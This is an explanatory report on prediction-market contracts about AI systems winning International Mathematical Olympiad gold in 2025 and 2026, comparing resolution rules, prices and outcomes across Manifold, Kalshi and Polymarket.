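The oldest of these contracts came out of an argument in November 2021 between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. They wanted to find a concrete event on which their views of AI progress differed. Christiano first said that IMO gold was more than five years away. After looking up old problems and medal cut-offs, he gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold between 2022 and 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms.

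Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation rather than money. Each would earn credit according to the probability he had given to the actual outcome. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold would earn him log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit of "epistemic credit". If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, because both men had considered that outcome more likely. One reader calculated that, if each man started with 1,000 units of play money, this was equivalent to Christiano staking 333 units against 37 of Yudkowsky's.

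Christiano originally added that anyone who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky double the weight if Yudkowsky won. A reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update much less, and moved the remark to a footnote.

He also said in advance how an AI gold would change his other forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI capabilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would change these forecasts less if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. That is roughly what happened in 2025, when both laboratories' models failed on problem 6.

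In their bet, Yudkowsky forecast the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", whereas Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. The Manifold market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve to "Yes" if either man acknowledged success, so traders had to guess which version would count.

Some traders strongly disliked this arrangement. One argued that solutions to IMO problems appear online almost immediately, so any model released late in 2025 would have been exposed to them, and the market would then depend on whether "two random people" considered the test fair. He also pointed out that the market was tilted towards "Yes" because only one of the two judges had to say yes. Both complaints were fair, but traders could ask these judges what they meant, which they couldn't do on Polymarket.

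Christiano answered at length before the 2025 contest. He would concede after a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold. His criteria on Manifold covered most of the points that people later argued about:

- The proofs could be in ordinary language or in any formal system.
- He expected companies to grade their own models and would accept their conclusion if it looked defensible to him.
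- The system had to finish each day's three problems within four and a half hours.
- A company could let its system generate many candidate proofs and choose among them, but it could not run a hundred separate attempts and report the one that won gold.
- The developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems. He would give them the benefit of the doubt if the attempt came within a week of the contest.

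The list did not include open release, so OpenAI's announcement on 19 July, with its published proofs and its own panel of graders, was close to what Christiano had said he would accept. He didn't need the IMO's certification of Google's result. The market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's post, although one reader of the original bet thought the result did not yet count. Another reader later reported that the market had resolved to "Yes", "with Paul confirming".

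Christiano's prediction of how AI would win gold matched events less closely than his criteria did. He had thought he was most likely to lose the bet to a conventional theorem prover in a lucky year, probably one with a gold cut-off of 28 or below. Instead, language models reached the gold standard in 2025, when the cut-off was 35.

The price had swung widely before that. Soon after the market opened in 2022, one trader's betting lowered it from 58% to 40%. In early 2025, after OpenAI's reasoning models had improved, it traded between 81% and 85%, and around 12 July it stood at 45%. Mowshowitz wrote in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that gold was unlikely according to prediction markets, which fits the last days before the announcement better than the preceding months.

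The market's page has also carried the label "resolved Dec 9, N/A". This almost certainly refers to a parallel sweepstakes version, which offered prizes that winners could turn into cash, and not to Manifold cancelling the play-money bet. The label was already there in the spring of 2025, before the contest, so it must date from December 2024. When a trader asked why the sweepstakes version had closed, the reply was that its criteria were "not really good enough for a sweepstakes market". The play-money version continued with the same criteria.

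### Manifold's other contracts

Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* left less to judgement. The AI had to earn a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems within the students' time limit, without internet access and without having seen the problems before. It could work in Lean or in ordinary language and use any amount of computing power. Reliable publications had to report the result by 20 August. The short deadline gave a laboratory time to publish while reducing the risk that the solutions would enter a model's training data.

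By the companies' own accounts, both July results met these conditions, so this market should have resolved to "Yes". Its final resolution is not on record. The market's price was 44% around the start of July 2025, and Manifold showed 52% at another point before the contest.

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, a much smaller contract, is the closest comparison with Polymarket's. For each of its eight subjects, an AI had to win gold in the competition itself by the end of 2025. Taken literally, that is at least as strict as Polymarket's opening sentence. But the contract named no outside resolution source, and its creator resolved the mathematics option to "Yes" after a commenter posted Google DeepMind's announcement. Nobody in the discussion objected that an AI cannot receive a medal. Only 16 people traded, for play money, so they had little reason to dispute the result. Still,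 it shows how an ordinary reader applied wording close to Polymarket's.

The contract that resolved to "No" was Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*. Its creator defined access generously, requiring only that the public knew of the model and that some people outside the laboratory could run it and produce the solutions. Internal systems such as AlphaProof did not qualify, and neither did the two models that won gold in July. The creator resolved the market on 29 July, citing MathArena's tests, in which no public model came close to gold.

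A trader objected that Huang and Yang had just reported solving five problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, and that others might find more such methods if the market stayed open. The creator replied that their procedure had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He argued that anyone who already knows the answers can steer a model towards them, in the extreme case by putting the solution in the prompt and asking the model to repeat it. As a test of his decision, he offered to refund every "Yes" bettor twice what they would have won if someone found a prompting method that earned gold on the 2025 problems, and exactly the same method with the same models earned gold or nearly so on the 2026 problems.

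He was right that a method designed after the solutions are public is weaker evidence than one fixed beforehand. But the trader had a point about the timing, because the contract required only the *model* to be accessible before the contest, and nine days gave outsiders little time to try.

Traders expected the access condition to matter a lot. In early July, Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* stood at 12%, while the markets on any AI were around 45%. If the two prices are comparable, traders put the chance that a published model would reach gold, given that any AI did, at about one in four. The 12% is a rough figure because the market had only nine traders. The IMO Grand Challenge required an AI to be fully open source before the contest, which is stricter than publication, so a Yes share that depended on the Grand Challenge alone should have been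 worth even less.

### Kalshi's contract

Kalshi listed its market as *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*. According to the short summary for traders, it resolves to "Yes" if an AI "has won the gold medal" at the Olympiad before 1 January 2026. Under the formal terms, in Kalshi's *IMOAI*, the contract pays only if someone has won the IMO Grand Challenge or the "AIMO Grand Prize" by that date. These terms do not mention a medal. The Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets decide the outcome.

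Kalshi's terms spell out the strict reading of Polymarket's rules. A holder of Yes shares on Polymarket could argue that a gold-medal score was enough, or that a progress prize counted as "the prize". Kalshi's terms rule out both arguments. The contract was still not much clearer to a casual buyer, because its title and summary presented it as a question about a gold medal.

Kalshi's listing and terms do not show how it settled the market. Only "No" fits the terms, since there is no sign that anyone had won either award by the end of 2025.

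Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had a volume of $88,019 and a Yes price of about 30 cents in spring 2025. At about that time, a trader on Manifold wrote that "money markets" stood at 30% while Manifold stood at 70%. Someone replied that the money markets were probably about an open-source AI. It is unclear from the comment whether Polymarket was one of them.

The gap gives a rough estimate of how likely traders thought the named bodies were to recognise a gold-medal score if an AI achieved one. If 70% was the chance of such a score and 30% the chance of one that the bodies would recognise, the estimate is about 43% (0.30 ÷ 0.70). It is shaky, because different people trade on the two sites and buyers are less willing to pay when real money is tied up until December. But part of the gap probably did come from the rules, which means that some traders were reading them months before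 the contest.

| Contract | What had to happen | Who decided | Chance of "Yes" before 19 July 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, Yudkowsky–Christiano bet | Gold-medal score by an AI built before the contest | Yudkowsky or Christiano | 45% around 12 July | Yes |
| Manifold, reported within a month | Gold-medal score under the students' time limit | The market's creator | 44% around 1 July | Yes under its rules; resolution not on record |
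| Manifold, several Olympiads | "Win Gold" in the competition | The market's creator | Not known | Yes |
| Manifold, publicly accessible model | Gold-medal score by a model outsiders could run | The market's creator | Not known | No |
| Kalshi | IMO Grand Challenge or AIMO grand prize won | Kalshi, relying on the two bodies | About 30% in spring | No under its terms; settlement not on record |
| Polymarket, 2025 | Gold medal, or a win under either source | UMA oracle, relying on the two bodies | Not known | Almost certainly No |

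### Polymarket's multi-event contract

A Yes share in *Nothing ever happens AI edition* was a bet against five events: AI winning IMO gold, *TIME* magazine naming artificial intelligence its Person of the Year, and high scores on three AI tests, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2. Unlike the main market, this contract could be extended to 31 January 2026 if information about one of the events came late. If nothing clear had emerged by then, it would resolve to "Yes".

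The contract drew $211,000 in volume from 1,278 traders, more than the main market had. Its listing does not show the formal result, but Yes shares traded at up to 99.9 cents near the end, so it very probably resolved to "Yes", meaning that none of the events had happened.

That outcome would be consistent with "No" in the main market but does little to confirm that answer. Someone who believed Google had won IMO gold in July could also have bought Yes shares here, because the contract covered only events from 19 September onwards. The full rules, which Polymarket published as two image files, may define the IMO item more precisely than the summary does.

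### Perfect scores in 2026

At the next Olympiad, held in Shanghai in July 2026, AI systems this time achieved full marks. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu), solved all six problems for 42 points. Huawei announced the same score for its system Celia. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) quotes Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, congratulating Huawei on "a perfect score of 42 points". The article reads like a company press release, but the quotation resembles the confirmation Dolinar gave Google in 2025.

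The procedure was more orderly than the year before. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions within a set time. RedNote said that the test prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the answers. Seven of the 666 students got full marks.

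Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four reached the same score, 42 points, without official grading, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

None of this clearly met the terms of the IMO Grand Challenge or AIMO, the two bodies that Polymarket's 2026 market relied on. RedNote came closest, because it promised to release dots-note-3.0 as open source "in the near future". But that was too late for the IMO Grand Challenge, and there is no sign that AIMO had approved the IMO's testing of company models as a competition for its prize.

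### The fall in Polymarket's 2026 market

The price of a Yes share in *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* was high before the contest and collapsed after AI systems scored above the gold medal cutoff.

| Time in 2026 | Price of a Yes share |
|---|---|
| April | 78 cents |
| May | 60 to 72 cents |
| June | 70 to 82 cents |
| Late July, after the perfect scores | 57 cents |
| August | 15 to 22 cents |

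By the spring, few people could have doubted that some AI would reach a gold-medal score in July, since two had done so the year before. The price was mostly an estimate of whether the rules would count such a score. At 78 cents, it was remarkably high, because the 2025 market had the same rules and its traders had ended the year pricing "No" at 99.9 cents. Some buyers may have hoped that an openly shared model would win the AIMO grand prize, but more had probably relied on the title and their memory of the 2025 news.

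The perfect scores could only have raised the chance that an AI had reached gold, so the price must have fallen because traders became less confident that the result would count under the market's rules. Most likely, buyers expected a payout soon after the contest, did not get one, and then read the rules or sold to people who had read them. The late-July price of 57 cents, about a week after the announcements, fits traders discovering the problem gradually better than all at once, and the 2025 price may have followed the same path.

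The market was tiny, however, and its prices are much less reliable than the 2025 market's. Polymarket showed total volume of $10,014 by August, about 1% of the 2025 market's. On one day in April, trading totaled $1.82 and open orders about $2,600. By June, Struct counted 99 traders, and the largest of the last 25 trades was worth about $70. One person bought No shares at about 18 cents, taking the other side of many of the purchases at 82 cents. A few hundred dollars could have moved the price a long way in either direction, and someone who had read the rules closely would have earned too little from correcting a wrong price to bother.

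The August prices are the latest available. The market stays open until 31 December 2026 and would still resolve to "Yes" if either of the two named bodies made a declaration before then.
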